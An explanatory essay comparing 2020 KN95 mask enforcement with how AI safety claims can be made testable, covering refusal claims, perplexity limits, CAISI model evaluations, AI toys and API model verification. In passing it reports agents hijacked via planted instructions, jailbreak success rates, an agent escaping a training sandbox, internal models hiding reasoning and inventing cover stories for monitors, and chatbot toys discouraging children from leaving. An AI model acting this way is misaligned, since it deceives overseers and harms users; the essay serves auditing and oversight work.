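The FDA kept tightening the authorization after May. On 6 June it specified more precisely which regulators' decisions it would accept, and it stopped authorizing any listed respirator that a hospital had decontaminated. On 15 October it closed the list to new models. *FDA reissues Chinese respirator EUA, but freezes new additions* (Oakes, 2020) quotes an FDA assessment that hospitals had by then been slow to adopt KN95s and that many of the masks were "sitting in warehouses unused". Those unused stocks suggest the May removals did little lasting harm to supply, though they cannot show how much a particular hospital needed the removed masks that spring.

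The FDA (2021) revoked the whole authorization effective 6 July 2021. It said that approved N95s had become easier to get, that the CDC no longer recommended unapproved substitutes, and that health care facilities had to comply with a new workplace safety rule by the same date. The FDA had accepted more risk only while hospitals had no better choice. It did not cite poor test results, and even a Chinese respirator that filtered 99% lost its authorization.

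### Prosecutions

American prosecutors brought separate criminal cases against a few sellers to punish false claims, which delisting or relabeling a mask did not do. In June 2020 they charged King Year, a Chinese company, in connection with 495,200 masks it had allegedly made in about two weeks that April. The company allegedly put the NIOSH and FDA logos on its packaging without approval from either agency and circulated false documents to vouch for the masks, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Manufacturer Charged with Exporting Misbranded and Defective Masks*.

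Later that month prosecutors charged another Chinese company, Crawford Technology, in connection with the sale of 140,400 KN95s to a company in New Jersey. Law360's *Chinese Co. Charged With Selling Defective Respirator Masks* (2020) reported that NIOSH had found the masks filtered 22.33% of particles on average. The average was a reasonable figure to use against a seller who had advertised 95%, though an average can mislead buyers.

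Charges are only allegations, and American courts have much more power over American sellers than over a manufacturer whose staff and factory are in China. In October 2024, a Florida company, JDM Supply, and two people associated with it pleaded guilty in a case about face masks shipped to hospitals as N95s early in the pandemic, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Company Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Sell Misbranded N95 Masks* (2024). A California company and three people who owned and managed it agreed to plead guilty in the same scheme, according to the department's *California Company Charged with Conspiring to Sell Misbranded N95 Masks to Hospital* (2024). Those cases took more than four years to reach a plea, whereas the FDA removed the doubtful KN95s from its list in less than five weeks.

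## Writing an AI safety claim that a test can refute

Sellers of bad KN95s had little room to dispute a test result. They had promised a filtration efficiency of at least 95%, and the standard named on the packet fixed the test conditions, such as the airflow. The promise covered every mask, so a seller could not excuse a bad one by pointing to a good average.

Each of these features suggests a question to ask about an AI safety claim:

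1. What does the claim measure?
2. What result would make it false?
3. What are the test conditions, including the requests, the system's settings and how hard the tester may try?
4. Which versions of the system does it cover, and in which products?

A 95% filter may let some particles through, but no mask may fall below 95%. The last question can be applied to an AI system by substituting requests for particles and versions of the system for masks. A developer can then allow for an occasional bad answer and still make a firm claim, as long as the claim holds for each version on offer. Averaging the results of a well-guarded app and a poorly guarded API would hide the API's failures, much as a mean would have hidden the bad NAFY masks.

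A claim can answer all four questions and still be impossible for outsiders to refute if only the company has the evidence. Some AI claims are too vague to test, others are precise but depend on evidence outsiders can't get, and a few have both problems.

### An error rate in a hospital advertisement

Pieces Technologies sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' records. It advertised error rates that look as testable as the 95% on a mask. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company put its rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below 1 per 100,000. Pieces used "hallucination" to mean incorrect or misleading output, according to HIPAA Journal. The two figures are equal, so any difference between the claims depends on what "critical" and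 "severe" mean.

The figures supply a quantity and a threshold. They do not tell a hospital what the 100,000 are. Suppose that a hospital produces 200 summaries a day, each with 300 words in 20 sentences, and that the software makes severe errors at exactly the advertised rate:

| If the rate is per 100,000 | The hospital gets one severe error about every |
|---|---|
| summaries | 500 days |
| sentences | 25 days |
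| words | 40 hours |

A doctor might accept the first of these and refuse to work with the last.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. Paxton's office said that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had not misrepresented its hallucination rate, and paid nothing in the settlement.

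The settlement required Pieces to explain its numbers over the next five years, but it did not set an error rate for the company to meet. Under the main duty, quoted in Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), when Pieces uses a metric in its marketing, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how anyone acting for the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor. Pieces must also give every customer documents covering the product's intended purpose, its known or reasonably knowable limitations, and how its use or misuse could cause harm.

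This was a sensible remedy for an ambiguous number. A hospital could not repeat the calculation on its own patients from the advertisement alone, but it could with a definition of "severe" and a description of the method. Hospitals are unusually well placed to do this because they have both the summaries and the original records. If the rate is per summary, clinicians who found two severe errors in 1,000 summaries could reject the claim with some confidence. Software that met the advertised rate would make two or more severe errors in only about one such check in 20,000.

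"Likely inaccurate" is still a much less definite verdict than a NIOSH measurement. NIOSH could compare a mask's measured filtration efficiency with the promised 95%, and nobody needed to debate what counted as a particle.

### Rewriting a claim about refusals

Claims that a system resists misuse are often vaguer. For example, "the model refuses dangerous requests" literally means that it refuses all of them, so anyone with an account could refute the claim with one transcript of the model complying. But the developer could defend the claim against almost any evidence by replying that it never meant every request, that the request was not really dangerous, or that it had since updated the model.

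Here is a testable version, with invented numbers:

> Version 4.1 of the model gives useful help with fewer than 2% of 500 requests about making biological weapons. An outside body wrote the requests, and the developer has not seen them. Skilled testers may make up to 50 attempts at each request, and two biologists judge the answers. The claim applies separately to the app and the API, with their normal filters on.

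Outside testers can now refute the claim by getting useful help with ten of the 500 requests through either product. They need ordinary access to version 4.1, saved transcripts, and biologists who can tell a useful answer from a confident but worthless one. The biologists are probably the hardest to arrange, because deciding whether an answer is useful takes expert judgement, unlike a particle count. The developer should publish the rule for settling disagreements before anyone runs the test.

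The limit on effort can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose a single attempt to get round a model's safeguards works 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, a tester who makes 50 attempts at a request will get through about 40% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much harder to get through than others and a skilled tester learns from each failure, so the true figure could be well above or below 40%. A developer could honestly report 1% and an auditor 40% for the same model, and a reader can't interpret either figure without knowing how many attempts were made at each request.

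Naming the version also prevents a company from dismissing a failed test as a test of a different product. Companies can change their filters easily, so if a claim refers only to "the model", nobody can tell whether the test was of the product the company meant.

A model that refuses everything would still pass the test in the rewritten claim. Similarly, a sheet of plastic would stop every particle, which is one reason NIOSH normally tests breathing resistance as well as filtration. To rule out blanket refusal, the developer could add a second threshold, such as requiring the same version to answer at least 95% of 500 ordinary biology questions.

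### Judgements that the risk is low

When a company concludes in a risk report that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it is weighing many pieces of evidence together, and no single test checks that conclusion. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is dangerous, and it is also a weak test. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 95%. If it were 10% a year, the chance would still be 59%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show whether the risk was 1% a year, which many people might tolerate, or 10%, which hardly anybody would.

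Even outsiders who see the company's evidence may not get a clear pass or fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, had extensive access to Anthropic when it judged how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, so readers cannot retrace the judgement. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Even if all the evidence had been published, outsiders could have argued about the conclusion but might not have been able to refute it.

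They can refute the premises, though. Suppose a company considers its model low-risk partly because the model cannot carry out a long hacking operation without human help. If an outsider shows the released model doing so, the premise is false. The conclusion might still hold, since the company may also rely on safeguards, but the company would have to argue for it again. A risk report would be much easier to check if the company listed each premise along with the result that would change its mind.

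### "Tested before release" and other procedures

Some claims are about what a company did or will do. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei also said that Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

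The 14-day promise is nearly as precise as the mask claim. It specifies a quantity (days), a threshold (14) and a scope (every new frontier model). An auditor would still want to know when the 14 days begin and whether, for example, asking the model to fix a bug in the training code counts as using it to improve a later one. The main obstacle, though, is access to the evidence. If Anthropic's engineers started using a model on day nine, the evidence would be in the company's own logs, which the public can't see.

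OpenAI has made a similar claim about the past, saying that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. To check that claim, an outsider would need to know which models the pause covered and how long it lasted, and to see records of what the company's computers were doing during that time.

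Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. An evaluator with that access could catch a breach of the 14-day wait. Until evaluators have that access, the public has to take the claim on trust, even though it is precise.

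"Outside experts tested this model before release" is easier to refute in one respect, because a named tester can deny it. But it would still be true if the experts had the model for only an afternoon, could not switch off its filters, or found serious problems, or if the developer changed the model afterwards. The FDA learned in 2020 that both good and bad masks came with satisfactory test reports, and a bare statement that testing took place is weaker evidence than a report. A useful claim would name the testers and the model version they tested, state how long they had and what access they got, and include their findings.

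### The dispute over a common yardstick

Even precise claims are hard to compare if every developer chooses its own measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would use it to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each step in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and lower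 is better for both.

Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

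Perplexity measures capability, not safety. Two models can have the same low perplexity even if one is well guarded against misuse and the other is unguarded. A developer that met a perplexity limit would have shown only that its model was no stronger than the limit allowed, and even that is doubtful.

The proposal is only half finished as a testable claim. It has a quantity to measure, but Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The test conditions are also unsettled. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) explain that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. That code is private, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,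 Mowshowitz (2026) objects that developers also split text into tokens in different ways and train on different data, which changes the scores and makes companies hard to compare. The test conditions look fixable, since Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that a competent third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of text for every company.

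Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss describes a model after pretraining and does not reflect what the model later gains from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards it for good answers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

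| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 put GPT-4.5 roughly a year ahead on this measure.

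The second drawback Kaplan names is that cheating would be very easy. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In a comic example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Mask sellers wanted their products to look better than they were, but a developer under a capability limit gains by making its model look worse, so an auditor has to find out the most the model can do.

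The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A limit on loss would miss some gains in capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores have risen about half as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier. If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

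Kaplan's figures are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had himself listed progress outside pretraining as a problem, so the two disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan would track overall capability after training, how much AI speeds up AI research, and models' ability to evade the systems that monitor them. Only the last is close to a safety property. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies to verify the numbers. Auditors would need to verify his own evidence too, because its capability scores come from a private version of an index, just as OpenAI's losses come from private code.

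### What the numbers leave out

Kaplan's third point applies well beyond perplexity. Once a company's permission to proceed depends on a number, the company has a reason to work on that number and neglect whatever it does not cover. If auditors accept only claims with a quantity and a threshold, developers may treat safety as a list of things that are easy to count, such as refusals. It is much harder to measure whether a model gradually makes its users more dependent on it, or whether it would behave well in a situation that nobody has thought to test. The mask claim had the same weakness, since the 95% figure did not cover how well the mask fit.

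Even so, vaguer claims would not have helped the wearer of a loose mask. If the importers had promised "excellent protection" instead of 95% filtration, the mask would have fit no better, and the FDA would have had a harder time removing masks that filtered 10%. Larsen and colleagues support perplexity limits for a similar reason, despite their own criticisms of them. They think a concrete metric is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument for safety, and that developers could amend the standard as its faults emerged.

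The Pieces settlement is a reasonable model for combining the two. It required the company to define its numbers and to describe in writing the limitations and possible harms that no error rate would capture. An AI developer could similarly set thresholds for the properties it can measure and label the rest as judgement. But buyers and regulators may read only the numbers, as most people did with the 95%.

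## Getting hold of the AI system the claim is about

NIOSH could test any mask that its owner was willing to mail in. An auditor checking a claim about an AI system also needs the product. She can download some very capable models for free, buy others inside toys, and pay to send questions to many more. But the more of a system the supplier keeps on its own computers, the less sure she can be of what she is testing, and she can't buy a company's internal models at all.

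### Downloading the model

Open-weight models are the easiest to get hold of. CAISSI, the US testing centre, has evaluated several, mostly under its earlier name, CAISI. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

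Some of the tests measured how well the models resisted misuse. The testers sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Other tests covered agent hijacking. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can try to hijack it by planting instructions in something it will read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in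 37% of tests of that task, compared with 4% for the American models.

Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the vendors' APIs. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of the other three. The DeepSeek results therefore describe the model a company would get by downloading the weights. They may not describe DeepSeek's own app, where DeepSeek can add filters.

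CAISI had an interest in the results. The Trump administration's AI plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". In spring 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests. Anyone can repeat the public benchmarks, because the weights are still available, but not the private ones.

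### What CAISI found in 2026

CAISI has since caught a large gap between a developer's figures and its own. DeepSeek's figures for its V4 Pro model put it level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed itself to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Here are five of the nine:

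| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 44% | 60% |

One possible explanation is that public questions were in DeepSeek's training data. That would fit the wide gaps on the last two rows, but the gap on the public hacking puzzles is almost as wide. DeepSeek may instead have chosen to report the tests that suited it. These claims are about capability, not safety, but an outside body refuted them without needing anything from the developer.

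CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how such a test works. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 June, and CAISI's report is dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on rented servers. It chose a compressed version that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It then checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks, as the Boston mask study checked its own by testing N95s.

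In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it. But when CAISI asked it to build working exploits for known software flaws, without stating any malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

Z.ai had reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had the product but no safety figures from the developer to check. Mask testers would have had the same difficulty if a seller had printed no claims on the packet. With internal models, the usual problem is that the developer publishes figures but outsiders can't get the model to check them.

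The report also shows how much CAISI depended on the American companies. CAISI measured the full abilities of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview on versions that had some safeguards switched off and that the public could not buy. It tested safeguards on the public versions of Opus and GPT-5.5. An outsider who paid for access could repeat much of the safeguard comparison but not the comparison of full abilities, because they would learn little from a blocked request about what the model can do.

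### When open weights are not enough

An auditor who downloads a model can confirm that it is an exact copy by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. KN95 buyers had no such check against counterfeits.

But users can also change their own copies. One technique, abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without altering it, and warns that its results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. A developer's claim that an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests can be true of the file on Hugging Face but false of an edited copy. An auditor should test both versions if the claim is about what criminals could do with the model.

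A developer may also release a model's weights after launching the product. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is joint work by the British and American institutes. A delay like this gives testers a chance to find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model, whereas after the weights are out, testers can only warn people.

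Competitors can test open-weight models too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests by Anthropic, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both results. NIOSH turned away companies with masks to sell, but a company testing an open-weight model can't choose the sample, and a sceptic can download GLM-5.3 and run the attacks again. The result for Anthropic's models is harder to check because Anthropic can change those models' filters at any time.

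### Buying a talking bear

Some AI systems are sold inside physical products. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has published an annual report on dangerous toys for 40 years, mostly about hazards such as magnets and small batteries that children can swallow. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the group also tested toys with built-in AI chatbots.

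The testers examined four toys, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider: Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio; Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy of Singapore; and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Their makers marketed them for children between 3 and 12. Kumma did worst, giving detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussing a range of sexual topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes, as The National (2025) reported. The testers also wrote, in a passage of their report that FlowingData (2025) reproduces, that one toy introduced sexual ideas they had not raised. Two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving when they said they had to go.

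PIRG used the toys roughly as a child might, in long conversations. It found that the makers had put in guardrails, which varied in effectiveness and could "break down entirely". The length of the conversations matters because someone who asked each toy one rude question and wrote down the refusal could have passed a toy that failed after ten minutes. PIRG also tested the complete product, including any instructions the maker had added to the model.

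OpenAI, which supplied Kumma's model, suspended FoloToy within days, faster than the FDA ever acted on masks. A spokesperson told NPR (2025) that FoloToy had broken OpenAI's usage policies. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear and did an internal safety audit. By December it was selling Kumma again, and PIRG reported that the bear no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

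An AI toy is easier to correct than a mask in one way. Health Canada had to rely on importers to find their customers, whereas a company that runs the toy's model on its own servers can change every toy at once, including those already in homes. But changing the model also destroys the evidence of its earlier behavior. A hospital could keep a bad KN95 and test it again a year later, but a tester who wants to show how an AI toy behaved last month needs recordings, because the same toy may now behave differently.

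PIRG then looked at how toy makers get their models. It signed up with AI companies as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", and most required only an email address, a credit card and a ticked box, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. On three major platforms, the group built a simulated teddy-bear chatbot in less than 15 minutes. It also found more than 20 toys using OpenAI's models, and others using Google's Gemini, although Google's terms prohibited products for under-18s.

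PIRG's president, Park (2026), objects that AI companies are leaving children's safety to toy makers that nobody knows anything about. The tests support this objection. OpenAI had a policy against what the teddy bear Kumma did, but it took a consumer group's test of the toy to find the breach. A model supplier could also buy and test the toys to check whether its customers follow its rules.

### Which model answers an API request?

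An auditor who uses an API requests a model by name, but when she gets an answer, she can't see which model produced it. Several firms may offer the same open-weight model on their own machines, and each may alter it. A firm might compress the model to make it cheaper to run, train it further, or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by not using any hosted version. It warned that tests run through an API might give different results, especially tests of safeguards.

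One strange answer is weak evidence that an API is running a different model, because models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question in different ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) compares many answers at once. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a copy of the model she trusts, usually one she has downloaded, then tests whether one model could have produced both sets of answers.

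To measure how alike two answers are, the test lines them up and counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. It then combines three averages:

> gap = (similarity within the trusted pile) + (similarity within the API pile) − 2 × (similarity between the piles)

If the same model wrote both piles, answers from different piles resemble each other about as closely as answers from the same pile, so the gap is close to zero. Suppose instead that answers match at 30% of positions on average within each pile, but at only 25% between piles. The gap is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. The auditor has to find out how often chance would produce a gap that large, which she can do by comparing batches of answers from the trusted copy with each other.

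With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test caught altered models about 77% of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on commercial APIs offering four of Meta's Llama models. They tested 31 endpoints, each being one firm's version of one model, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published.

That is more than a third. It doesn't mean that 11 providers were cheating, because a mismatch could come from compression, a mistake in the settings or a deliberate change, and the altered model might be no less safe than the original. But a safety test of Meta's published weights would not have covered what customers of those 11 endpoints were using.

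*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking what AI providers run, describes a later refinement by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The auditor generates about 100 answers to the same prompt on her own copy of the model, then uses that copy's probabilities to rank the API's answer among them. If the API is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. Ranks that bunch together indicate that the API's model differs from her copy. Asking each question only once would also make the auditor harder to spot for a provider that wanted to give suspected auditors the genuine model and everyone else a cheaper one.

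*DiFR* itself goes further by using the random numbers involved in selecting a model's words. If the auditor knows the provider's random seed, the number from which the computer generates all the others, she can run the trusted copy with the same seed. An honest provider's tokens should then match almost exactly, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. She learns much more from each answer this way, and the method could detect heavy compression within about 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. However, the provider has to agree to use a seed she knows.

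In 2025 users complained that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 worked worse on some firms' servers than on Moonshot's own. Moonshot published the K2 Vendor Verifier, a tool that sends the same large set of requests to each firm. It checks whether each firm's copy makes tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software, when Moonshot's own service does, and whether those calls are in the right format. Some firms' copies produced many malformed calls. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it gains when its rivals look bad, but it published the tool so that they could run the checks themselves.

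These methods all need a trusted copy or the developer's own service to compare against. Nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of GPT-6, so an outsider can't show that the API is running the model described in the system card. She can send the same prompts every week and notice when the answers change, but she couldn't detect a replacement made before her first request because she would have no earlier answers to compare.

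### The Llama 4 that voters preferred

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case in which a developer advertised a score for one version of a model and released another. LMArena is a website that publicly ranks models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and announced an LMArena score of 1417, which put the model in second place.

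The small print described the model in that test as an "experimental chat version". Meta had adjusted it to suit human preferences, and it gave long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis. The downloadable version was much plainer. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it.

Meta did mention the experimental version, but a developer choosing a model would naturally have assumed that the second place belonged to the product on offer. Outsiders could show otherwise because Meta had published the weights. If Meta had offered Maverick only through an API, they could have pointed out the odd change of style but would have had more trouble proving that there were two models.

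Meta had also tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the Llama 4 release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025). This is like letting a mask manufacturer test 27 batches and report only the best. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and luck typically moved each score up or down by ten points. The highest score would then be about 20 points above the true value on average. An auditor can prevent this by asking the developer to name the version before the test and to disclose every other version it tried.

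### Models that are not for sale

Outsiders know internal models mainly by what they produce. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone with the training can check the proof. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face. These examples show that the models are very capable and sometimes dangerous, but not how often they misbehave.

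Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a cover story for the humans monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, and some may be trying to influence decisions at their own companies. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes the gap between its internal and released models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

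Some people at the companies want to stop releasing the most powerful models and use them only internally. This would keep the models away from criminals and careless customers, but it would also permanently prevent testers who buy products from getting hold of the most dangerous ones. The companies might then sell the results of a model's work, such as scientific or mathematical findings, without selling access to the model. A customer could check whether a proof was correct, but that would not show whether the model that wrote it had tried to escape from its sandbox.

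A programme modelled on the mask testing could therefore test older, released AI models thoroughly but miss the internal ones that most worry the companies' own staff. It would still be useful because a great many people use the released models. To test internal models, an auditor needs either the company's invitation or a law that grants access.

### Protecting people who test without permission

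NIOSH didn't need a manufacturer's consent to test its masks. An AI tester who buys access to a model usually has to accept terms of service, which may forbid bypassing the model's safeguards. To test whether a model will help with a weapon, she has to ask it for that help, so her requests look the same as a criminal's to the company's automatic filters. The company may close her account partway through the test, and she may also worry about being sued.

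Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), propose that AI companies make two promises. The legal promise is not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. The technical promise is not to suspend those people's accounts, or at least to give them a fair way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues prefer that someone other than the company decide which researchers qualify, because a company could favour friendly ones.

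Existing US protections cover only part of this. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and testing whether a chatbot gives children bad advice may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt people who test AI for bias and other harms from a law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers were hindered mostly by the platforms' control over access, such as account bans, which the exemption would not have changed. On that reasoning, a promise from the companies would help testers more than a change in copyright law.

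The best argument for some vetting is that a criminal might claim to be a tester. But vetting takes time and tells the company who is testing, so the company can treat those accounts differently. PIRG learned how little the AI companies checked their customers because it applied as an unknown toy business. If it had first registered as a safety researcher, the companies might have checked it more carefully than they check ordinary customers, making the test less useful.

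A safe harbour also doesn't give testers access to any new models. It protects people who examine models already on sale, so a company can comply with it fully while keeping its best model in-house.

### Proving that the audited model is the one in use

Suppose that an auditor has tested a model properly, with the company's help. A customer still wants to know that the model answering her is the one that passed. Hardware attestation can provide evidence of this. It relies on a chip with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has built in, and it works roughly as follows:

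1. During the audit, the chip computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded. The auditor publishes that hash with her results.
2. Later, when a customer connects, the chip on the company's server computes the hash of whatever it has loaded at that point and signs it with the secret key.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

If the hashes match, the customer has the audited model. A provider could not secretly substitute a compressed copy, and Meta could not have passed off one version of Maverick as another. Apple already does something similar for the AI requests that iPhones send to its servers. It publishes a log of its server software, and the phone sends data only to a machine that can prove it is running software from the log. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues propose running the audit inside protected hardware,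 which would keep the model's weights hidden from the auditor and the auditor's questions hidden from the developer.

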